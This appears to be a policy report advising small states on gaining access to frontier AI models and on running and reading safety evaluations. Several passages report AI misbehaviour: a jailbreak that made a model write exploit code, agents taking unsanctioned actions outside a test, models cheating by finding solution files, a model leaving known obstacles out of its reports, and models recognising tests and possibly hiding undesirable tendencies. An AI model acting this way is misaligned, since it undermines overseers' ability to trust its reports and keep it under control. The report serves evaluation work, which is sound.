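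In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own code before attackers had similar tools. The organisations soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements before gaining access. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and many suppliers whose software others rely on. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to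 the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Willison (2026) recorded the cut-off in a blog post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. His script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, failed at 9:59pm (4:59am on Saturday in Tallinn), four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

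The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said it repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones could do the same. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that reviewers at the US National Security Agency had also raised concerns. Evaluators abroad could not check either side's claims while the model was off.

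American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release it to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). These were more than 100 US companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). The department ended the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

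A customer who turned to OpenAI instead might have met a similar obstacle, because the US government had also asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The directive lasted 18 days, and a repeat could be worse for foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a future order could shut out foreigners while Americans keep their access, and Washington would face less pressure to lift it quickly.

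The order's wording also matters for the higher levels of access. The order applied to people wherever they were, so hosting the model on national soil would not have helped. An official seconded to Anthropic would have lost access along with the company's foreign staff. Britain's institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies.

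### Which small states were inside

Anthropic did not publish the countries in its June expansion. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, names 14 of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Only New Zealand, with a little over five million people, and Switzerland, with about nine million, fall below the ten-million limit of the Forum of Small States. Singapore and Estonia are not named, but the list is missing at least two countries, since Anthropic said there were more than 15.

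Readers can also infer little about a government from its country's presence on the list, because Anthropic admitted organisations rather than states. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a grid operator with 1.3 million customers would affect far fewer, but an attack on a software company in the same country might affect that many if the company sold its product worldwide. Even if that company were admitted, the government would learn only what the company chose to share. Small states can benefit from the programme without belonging to it, because when a partner repairs widely used software, everyone who installs the update gets the repair.

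A more realistic route for a small state's cybersecurity agency is probably Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted organisations access for specific defensive tasks. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of Asia-Pacific policy, said in October that any organisation may apply. This access might help an agency test the grid operator's network, but the permitted tasks may not include a broader study of how dangerous the model is.

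The European Union needed months to get Mythos 5. On 10 September, three months after the model's release, a spokesman confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received it and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic expected competitors to catch up with Mythos 5 in 6 to 12 months, and a large share of that time had already passed.

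The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and request access to their models, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that it struggled to get access, including to Mythos. ENISA gained access through what the spokesman called "constructive engagement". The EU's legal powers may still have improved its bargaining position, and a state of one million people outside the EU would have neither those powers nor a market of 450 million. Estonia and Malta have both through their EU membership, and should find out what ENISA will tell national agencies about its results.

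### Singapore's two agreements

Singapore has gone further than most small states in asking companies for access. On 12 June, hours before the US directive, IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. The two will explore ways to get access to frontier models for safety and security testing, and will develop tests together, including tests of how safely models work in different languages. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, notes that Microsoft is not a leading developer in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. IMDA replied that Microsoft has its own model and also offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud platform.

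An agreement with a cloud provider such as Microsoft could spare a small state from negotiating with every developer, but the provider can pass on only the access that developers allow. That access can also come later. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it was available first on Anthropic's own services, and customers of Microsoft, Amazon and Google waited longer. Singapore's agreement with Microsoft commits the two sides only to exploring access, so it should not count as access until Singapore names a model it has tested under the agreement.

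The agreement with Anthropic followed on 14 October, when the company opened an office in Singapore. The agreement covers safety, security and model evaluation; research on how people and businesses adopt AI; and responsible use in companies and government. Anthropic will hold technical exchanges with Singapore's safety and assurance institutions on evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Sellitto said the agreement does not give Singapore priority access to models before their commercial release (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety pact*).

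The practical cooperation is modest but useful. Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions since 2023, including on a project to find weaknesses in its models in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. In the week of the signing, it and the Singapore AI Safety Institute trained officials and civil society experts to evaluate models. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann said the company was working to bring frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, but he gave no date.

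Few small states have more bargaining power with Anthropic than Singapore. By Anthropic's count, Singapore ranks second of 121 countries in use of Claude relative to population. More than 1,500 engineers in its government technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool, and its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment round in the company in February 2026. Singapore still did not get pre-release access, so a country of 1.3 million with no stake in the company should probably not make such access its main request. The investment also gives Singapore a financial interest in a company whose models it evaluates, so others have some reason to ask how separate its roles as investor and evaluator are.

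Anthropic's agreements with other governments vary. Australia's, signed in March 2026, provides for joint safety and security evaluations, and Anthropic will share its findings on new abilities and risks with the country's AI Safety Institute. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) likens this to the company's agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, but Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes Japan's more narrowly, as an exchange of information and good practice on evaluation methods. Anthropic announced a safety agreement with South Korea on 17 June, when Fable 5 was unavailable to users in Korea and everywhere else. BABL AI's *Anthropic Expands Global Public-Sector Footprint With Japan AI Safety Agreement* describes Iceland's arrangement with the company as a pilot in national education.

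### Terms to ask for

A memorandum of understanding with an AI company usually records intentions and contains little that either side can enforce. A small state should therefore put the terms it cares about most into a contract, perhaps the one under which its ministries buy the company's services. It can also offer something in return, such as tests in a language that few of the company's engineers can read.

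An access agreement should name the models it covers, say whether it includes later versions, and list the staff who may use them and the tests they may run. It should explicitly permit attacks on the safeguards, because the company may otherwise treat the tests as misuse and close the account. The US government has obtained the widest scope. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government computing power for testing and expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Australia has joint evaluations, and Singapore has testing without early access.

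Notice of withdrawal is harder to get, because a company cannot promise more warning than its own government gives it, and Anthropic got less than five hours. A company can promise months of notice before it retires a model for commercial reasons, and an immediate call when a government forces it to act. The state should also ask to keep access to an older model during a suspension, which would have been possible in June, and to be among the first to regain access afterwards. Regaining access early would depend on the US government, so diplomats should raise it with US officials as well. No government appears to have announced any of these terms.

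The right to publish is in dispute even for private evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private talks because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what they publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers say when the cuts were large. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) also mentions a more generous contract, under which reviewers can publish confidential details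 without the developer's consent.

A new unit in a small state should expect the stricter treatment. It could let the company check its findings for trade secrets if the company has to finish within, say, 14 days and the unit may say that something was removed. It should not accept limits on what it tells its own ministers, who may need the full result long before the public does. Britain's institute regularly publishes findings about companies' models, which suggests it has considerable freedom in practice, but no small state has announced a comparable right.

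The unit should also watch for exclusivity clauses. Reuters reports that the talks covered a rule barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time. A large institute could assign different people to each company, but a team of two would have half its staff tied to a single developer.

Rules on data handling matter because test questions can be sensitive. A set of prompts might reveal unrepaired flaws in the grid operator's network, or questions the unit plans to reuse next year. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. The state should ask who can read its prompts during that time and where the company stores them, and should forbid their use in training. Hosting within the country would settle only where the prompts are stored. No state is publicly known to have received an exemption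 from the 30-day retention.

Named contacts are the easiest term for a company to grant. The US government has again obtained the most, since Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside the government's evaluators. In Singapore, the company has committed to sharing information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", with no deadline. A local office may not help much with technical questions either, because the 12 jobs Anthropic advertised there in October were in fields such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. A small state should ask for the names of an engineer who knows the safeguards and a security officer who can be reached at night, with a deputy for each. It also needs someone on call at home, because it was already past midnight in Tallinn when the directive reached Anthropic on 12 June.

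## Running tests with a small team and reading the tests of others

A team of five can run a sound test of the benefits assistant that the state in the earlier example plans to buy. The most useful guide is *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. It covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. It does not cover building new tests or interpreting results, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). A small state has to do both, because nobody abroad has written a test of its benefit law. It will therefore also need some ordinary statistics and its own judgement.

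### One test from start to finish

The team first settles which decision the test will inform. Here, the benefits office must choose between opening the assistant to the public and keeping its telephone line for another six months. Before anyone sees a result, the team and the office agree in writing that the assistant may open if the top of the 95% interval for its failure rate is below 10%. This agreement, called preregistration, makes it harder for people who want the launch to relax the standard afterwards. The 10% limit should be based on the failure rate of the service that the assistant will replace. A benefits lawyer could mark a sample of the clerks' telephone answers, and if the clerks mislead 9% of callers, an assistant that misleads 5% is an improvement.

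The team then defines failure precisely enough that two people grading the same answer would agree. An answer might fail if a claimant who followed it would lose money, miss a deadline or claim something the law does not allow. Answers that refer the caller to a clerk are not failures, but the team counts them separately, because an assistant that referred every caller would never fail but would be useless. Some errors are much worse than others, so the office may decide to stop the launch if even one answer wrongly tells someone they cannot appeal.

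The best questions come from records of real calls, with the personal details removed and the topics in their usual proportions. The team should keep the spelling mistakes and half-explained situations. Benefits lawyers write the correct answers. If the assistant will also serve foreign residents in English, one translator translates the questions and another checks the translation, especially the names of benefits, which often have no English equivalent. The team keeps the questions off the internet and away from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the product to pass.

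NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploration, then using 70–80% of the rest to adjust the test and keeping 20–30% for the final run. A final run of 200 questions would then need a collection of about 670 to 1,000. But NAAIMES adds that the absolute numbers usually matter more than the percentages, and a team testing a finished product has little to adjust except its own marking instructions. Such a team could manage with 245 questions: five for exploration, 40 for practice and 200 that nobody tries on the assistant until the final run.

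The team tests the assistant as the supplier will deliver it, with its instructions and the documents it searches, because the underlying model might answer differently without them. The supplier agrees not to change the assistant during the test. The team records the date, the model version, the company hosting the model and the settings. The settings include reasoning effort, which controls how much computing the model uses for an answer, and temperature, which controls how much its wording varies. NAAIMES warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, and that the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts.

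After a few trial runs on the practice questions to catch faults, the team asks the assistant each of the 200 final questions five times, producing 1,000 answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. If each answer takes 5,000 tokens of reading and 1,000 of writing, the whole run costs only about $80.

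Marking takes much longer. Two people independently mark the 200 answers from the first round, and a benefits lawyer settles their disagreements. At five minutes an answer, the two markers need about 33 hours in total. An AI grader can mark the other 800, but the team must first compare its marks with the human ones.

Suppose human markers found ten failures among the first 200 answers. The grader flagged nine answers, of which seven were real failures, and missed the other three failures. It agreed with the markers on 195 of the 200 answers, or 97.5%, but a grader that passed every answer would have agreed on 95%. The team should therefore check what share of the real failures the grader caught, which here is seven in ten. With a grader this weak, the team should report the human marks as the main result and use the repeats mainly to find questions on which the assistant gives inconsistent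 answers.

Finally, the second evaluator reruns part of the test from the written instructions and reads the failed transcripts. Some failures may come from faults in the test, such as a reference answer based on last year's law. The full logs stay on a government system so that the team can repeat the test after an update. The example state set aside 14 weeks of work a year for this assistant. The first test might take nine weeks, including about three for writing questions, which would leave five for retests.

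### What the numbers can show

Ten failures in 200 questions is a rate of 5%, but another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If many teams ran such tests and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For ten failures in 200, the interval is about 2.7% to 9.0% using Wilson's method, which suits rare failures better than the usual textbook formula. The assistant therefore meets the office's standard. With twelve failures, the top of the interval would be 10.2% and the assistant would not meet the standard.

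A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 independent questions would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of up to about 1.5% is still plausible. For a service that answers 100,000 questions a year, that could mean 1,500 misleading answers.

| Independent questions | 95% interval if 5% fail | Highest plausible rate if none fail |
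|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 2.7% to 9.0% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 0.3% |

A small difference between two models' scores often doesn't show that one model is better. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of one model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly and another that answers 87. The uncertainty interval for the first score runs from 74% to 89%, which includes the second score, so there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better.

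Comparing two languages takes more questions than most people expect. Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of questions in English and 10% in the national language. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). The number of questions it needs in each language is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

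The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 200 questions in each language, the team would miss the difference slightly more than half the time. Detecting a gap between 5% and 15% takes only about 140 questions in each language.

The formula is for two unrelated sets of questions. If the team asks the same questions in both languages, it can use McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose verdicts differ between the two versions. Suppose the model fails 4% of questions in both languages, 6% only in the national language and 1% only in English. The failure rates are still 10% and 5%, but about 220 questions would be enough. This is a good reason to translate one set carefully instead of writing two.

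Asking the same 200 questions five times gives less information than asking 1,000 separate questions, because a question that confuses the assistant once will probably confuse it again. Statisticians measure how alike the answers to one question are on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 333, independent ones. If 50 of the 1,000 failed, the interval for the failure rate would be about 3.1% to 7.9%, instead of the 3.8% to 6.5% in the table. Rewording 20 questions ten ways each causes the same problem.

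### Tools

The team can use existing testing software instead of writing its own. Inspect, a free framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, sends questions to a model, handles errors, marks the answers and keeps the logs. Singapore's Moonshot does much the same. Both come with many public tests and let a team switch models without rebuilding the test. Inspect probably suits an evaluator who writes code every day, while Moonshot, with its multilingual tests, may suit a mixed team.

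Singapore's two starter kits are guides to designing a test. IMDA released the first in January 2026 for applications built on language models, such as chatbots, so it fits the benefits assistant. It released the second, for AI agents, on 14 October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the second kit helps a tester check which tools an agent used, what information it opened, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. A team would need this kit if the assistant could also submit claims on a caller's behalf.

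On the same day, IMDA named the first five companies accredited as AI testers under a scheme run by its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. A small state could hire one of them for extra capacity, but it would still need someone who can judge its work.

### Tests a small team should leave alone

Studies of whether AI helps amateurs do something dangerous need many participants. Suppose 10% of volunteers complete a difficult laboratory task with an internet search and 20% complete it with a model's help. A study would need about 200 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. It would also need a laboratory, biologists to supervise it and a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, so a team of five could not run it.

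A small team should also avoid measuring the upper limit of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or testing whether a model would sabotage its overseers. Both require elaborate test environments and long runs, and a result that looks safe is hard to interpret.

Testing safeguards in the national language is more realistic. The team can take dangerous requests that a larger institute has already vetted, translate them and record only whether the model refuses. It does not need a specialist to judge whether an answer would work. The team should not keep any answers the model does give on an ordinary laptop, and it should decide in advance who may see them, where to store them and whom to call at the company.

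Tests of agents need containment because an agent acts on real systems if it can reach them. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that in July 2026 agents being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions outside the test. The institute says these actions did no harm.

A five-person team that wants to test an agent should run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, on a copy of the benefits system filled with invented claimants. The agent should have no real passwords, a spending limit, and no internet connection unless the task requires one, and then only to sites on a short list. Someone should watch the run and be able to stop it. The team should also check that every task has a solution and tell the agent explicitly what it may not do. These precautions also make the results more reliable,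 because models can cheat in tests by searching the internet for answers or finding solution files, according to NAAIMES.

### Reading a system card

A small state has to rely on others to test for the dangerous capabilities. Most of these tests appear in system cards, where developers describe how they tested a new model and which safeguards they added. Developers publish many of these cards. In less than eleven weeks in late 2026, OpenAI alone published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A small team could give each card two hours and read in full only those for models that public bodies use.

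For any result that might affect a decision, the reader should find out who ran the test, which version of the model they tested, how hard they tried to elicit its abilities, and which safeguards were on. The reader should then check what the developer left out and whether anyone measured evaluation awareness. The same questions apply to reports from other institutes. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November in two versions, Astra and Sol, shows how to use them.

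*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two exploratory biology tests by OpenAI and a simulation of laboratory work by another organisation, Sequitur Research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers use outside assessors for specialised tests and for extra capacity in busy periods, as well as to check claims, so an outsider's involvement does not necessarily mean that someone checked the company's claims. It helps when the outsider publishes a separate report, as SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, did in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation but kept control of its methods.

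SecureBio's report also shows why it matters which version is tested. SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested whether the model would help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100%. With the full production safeguards on, every variant refused every request. The 2.1% figure is good evidence that outside testing can find a weakness before launch, but it would be badly wrong to quote it as a fact about the released product. OpenAI's card has a change log, so the reader should save a dated copy in case it is revised.

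Elicitation is harder to judge, but the reader can look for how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how much reasoning effort it was set to. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it tests safety at the lowest reasoning effort, because most people use the model that way, and tests capabilities at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but a benefits office that runs a model at high effort should not assume that safety scores from the lowest setting apply to its use.

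Sample size matters here as well. In Bio-Probe, one of the tests Turner describes, a model predicts 21 unpublished results of biological experiments, which came from seven academics. Using unpublished results is a strength because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training, but 21 is a very small sample. If a model predicted 15 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 50% to 86%.

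The meaning of a test score depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. On a test of practical virology knowledge, SecureBio found that Astra scored about 61% with the biology filters off, compared with 21.6% for human experts. That figure excludes questions the model refused, so it measures what the model knows, not what an ordinary customer could get from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 should be read with the same care, because the two models, like their predecessors, differ from each other only in their safeguards.

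Omissions from a card are easy to miss. A team can look for them by comparing the contents page with the previous card's and asking about any test that has disappeared. It can also search the card for the national language. If the language is not mentioned, the card contains no evidence that the safeguards work in it.

Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI places both versions at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. It found that resistance to jailbreaks had weakened, and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Both were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An official in the example state could use these findings to advise the grid operator to repair known flaws faster, the team to test the safeguards in the national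 language, and ministries that use the model as an agent to check that it has finished a task before accepting its report.

### When the model recognises the test

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who work at the evaluator Apollo Research and at OpenAI, write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that such awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of how models behave. Mowshowitz, who thought the earlier model was already highly aware, concludes that people should soon assume such models always know when they are being tested, though this goes further than the evidence he cites.

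Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may be hiding undesirable tendencies. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed the model reasoning about its test environment. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to hide them. It thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle whether this has happened, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The AI Security Institute has similarly acknowledged that its own sabotage tests might miss a model that acts only when it is confident of success.

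A small team cannot solve the problem of models recognising tests, but it can choose questions where this matters less. Recognising a test probably distorts results on legal accuracy less than results on honesty, although a model might take more care when it suspects a test. Questions in real callers' words give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than neat ones with numbered options. After launch, the team can mark a random sample of real conversations and compare the failure rate with the test's. If the logs include the model's written reasoning, the team can count how often it mentions being tested. A count of zero would be weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

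A reader of a system card should check whether the developer measured the model's awareness of being tested, how it did so, and whether the model behaved worse when it did not appear to suspect a test. A good score for honesty or obedience is weaker evidence without that comparison. Awareness matters less when the result is bad, because a model that helps with a dangerous request despite recognising the test has still helped.

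### What the International Network has agreed

The advice on testing and reporting overlaps with *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a short document that UK AISI posted for the International Network in February 2026. It followed a December 2025 meeting in San Diego and lists eight areas of agreement.

The members agreed that evaluators should state their objective before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and choose settings that suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. Even with little money, evaluators should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts. They should estimate uncertainty, test under realistic conditions, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider different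 languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

These principles are sensible, but they do not tell an official how many questions are enough or how well a grader must agree with people. They also came from negotiation among governments with their own interests. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the consensus preliminary and says it reflects much of the work of NIST's own AI centre. It adds that the centre will keep advocating for US interests in the Network. Little in the eight areas obviously favours any country, though, so a small state can safely use them as a checklist for the reports it writes and receives.

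The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm
- what evaluators should put first when money, people and time are short
- how much they should share about their methods
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises suggestions that members have since published on several of these. For testing whole systems, Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments and a mixture of rule-based, AI and human marking, which suits a product like the benefits assistant. Canada's institute favours openness by default, but would withhold dangerous material, working jailbreaks and a large share of the test questions,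 since developers could train on those questions. ISED also suggests giving the public, trusted governments and the developer different levels of detail. A small team could then send a company the full record of a weakness and publish only a summary.

The most important question for a small state is what to prioritize with limited resources, which the Network's July guidance still treats as open. France's institute advises evaluators to first ask which decision a test will inform and which result would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. That is good advice for testing a benefits assistant, but it is riskier for cyberattacks, given the British institute's warning about cheap tests. A light test that finds nothing may be a poor reason to stop. The Network's members plan to work next on tests of agents, which are harder for a small team to run safely.

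## Taking part in international evaluation

Government evaluators test models together mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is the only one with fewer than ten million people. Small EU states such as Estonia and Malta belong only through the EU, whose AI Office takes part in the Network, while Iceland, Norway and New Zealand are not members. Officials in these countries need to know what members get from the Network and whether their own country can get it another way.

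### How the Network works

The Network's members founded it in November 2024. They compare testing methods, write guidance and sometimes test models together. The Network has no legal power over developers and relies on its members' staff and computers.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Britain became coordinator, a role in which it helps shape their shared work. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In it, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says the Network's mission is to build trust, which the government wants because it expects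 trust to speed up AI adoption. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier in 2025, while Singapore and Canada still had it in theirs in July 2026.

The new name describes what the Network was already doing, since its joint tests were always meant to improve methods, not to rank models. Member governments therefore will not learn from the Network's publications whether a newly released model is dangerous. All the models named in the reports were already available to download, and the reports on the second and third exercises do not show which model got which score. Members may tell each other more in private.

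The Network's membership was unchanged when it met in Seoul in July 2026 and appears not to have changed since. As of October 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) had found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025.

### The three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Pilot | Safeguards in different languages; cybersecurity | Agents that leak data or help with fraud; cybersecurity |
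| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Languages | 14, in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Three benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language, plus two cybersecurity benchmarks |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |

In the pilot, the three leading institutes tested a model from Meta. The American institute ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot report credits other members with "input" but does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell what they did.

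*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, more ambitious exercise. Members translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks from English into nine other languages. Singapore put the prompts to both models using its Moonshot toolkit. Another AI model judged the answers, and speakers of each language then checked them. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different set-ups to see whether that changed the results.

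Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest on intellectual property. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Someone reading quickly could easily mark such an answer as safe. Adan and colleagues report that the AI judge disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, so the problem also affects languages with plenty of written material online.

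Vij and colleagues acknowledge several faults. Most languages had few markers and little cross-checking. Translators left English names in some prompts, and other prompts referred to Japanese celebrities whom people elsewhere would not know. The published results came from a single run in each language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which members tested two models as agents by giving them simulated tools, such as an email account or a file reader. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was risky because the user had left out a detail, such as which of two contacts with the same name the agent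 should write to.

Across the nine languages, the larger model behaved acceptably in 33–57% of tasks and the smaller one in 14–35%. The failures include both harmful actions and harmless tasks that an agent refused or, in some tasks, failed because it couldn't use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so the low scores do not mean that most failures were harmful.

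The sample was also small. The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average, and a score of 46% on 156 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 54%. The highest- and lowest-scoring languages probably differ, but most of those in between cannot be ranked. Even differences too large to be chance may come from translation. In some cases a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, and the tool then failed.

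The AI judges did worse with agents than with chat. One disagreed with human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. They were usually too lenient, and in one task they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents also identified the tools as fake and went ahead with a harmful task while warning against doing it in real life.

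Two members tried variations. South Korea found that the temperature setting made no significant difference to safety. France noticed that the judges had to identify the type of task they were marking, even though the evaluators already knew it, and wrote a simpler instruction.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office each ran two models on the same benchmarks and then changed one setting at a time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, though this might not hold for stronger models. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A team that never read the transcripts would have counted these failures as a lack of ability.

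Most of this is directly useful to a small team, and it is free. Any government can read the reports and check its own tests for the same faults. Members also gain experience in finding the faults, which is harder to get from a report.

### What Singapore and Kenya gained

Singapore helped lead all three exercises. In the last two it ran the main language tests, wrote the guide for markers, built the spreadsheet that calculated the scores and led the analysis. Other members therefore learned to test with Singapore's methods and software. They also supplied fluent speakers of Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Korean, whom an institute in Singapore would have struggled to hire. About 12 of the named authors in each report are from Singapore, by Adan and colleagues' estimate, and a country of one million could not spare so many people.

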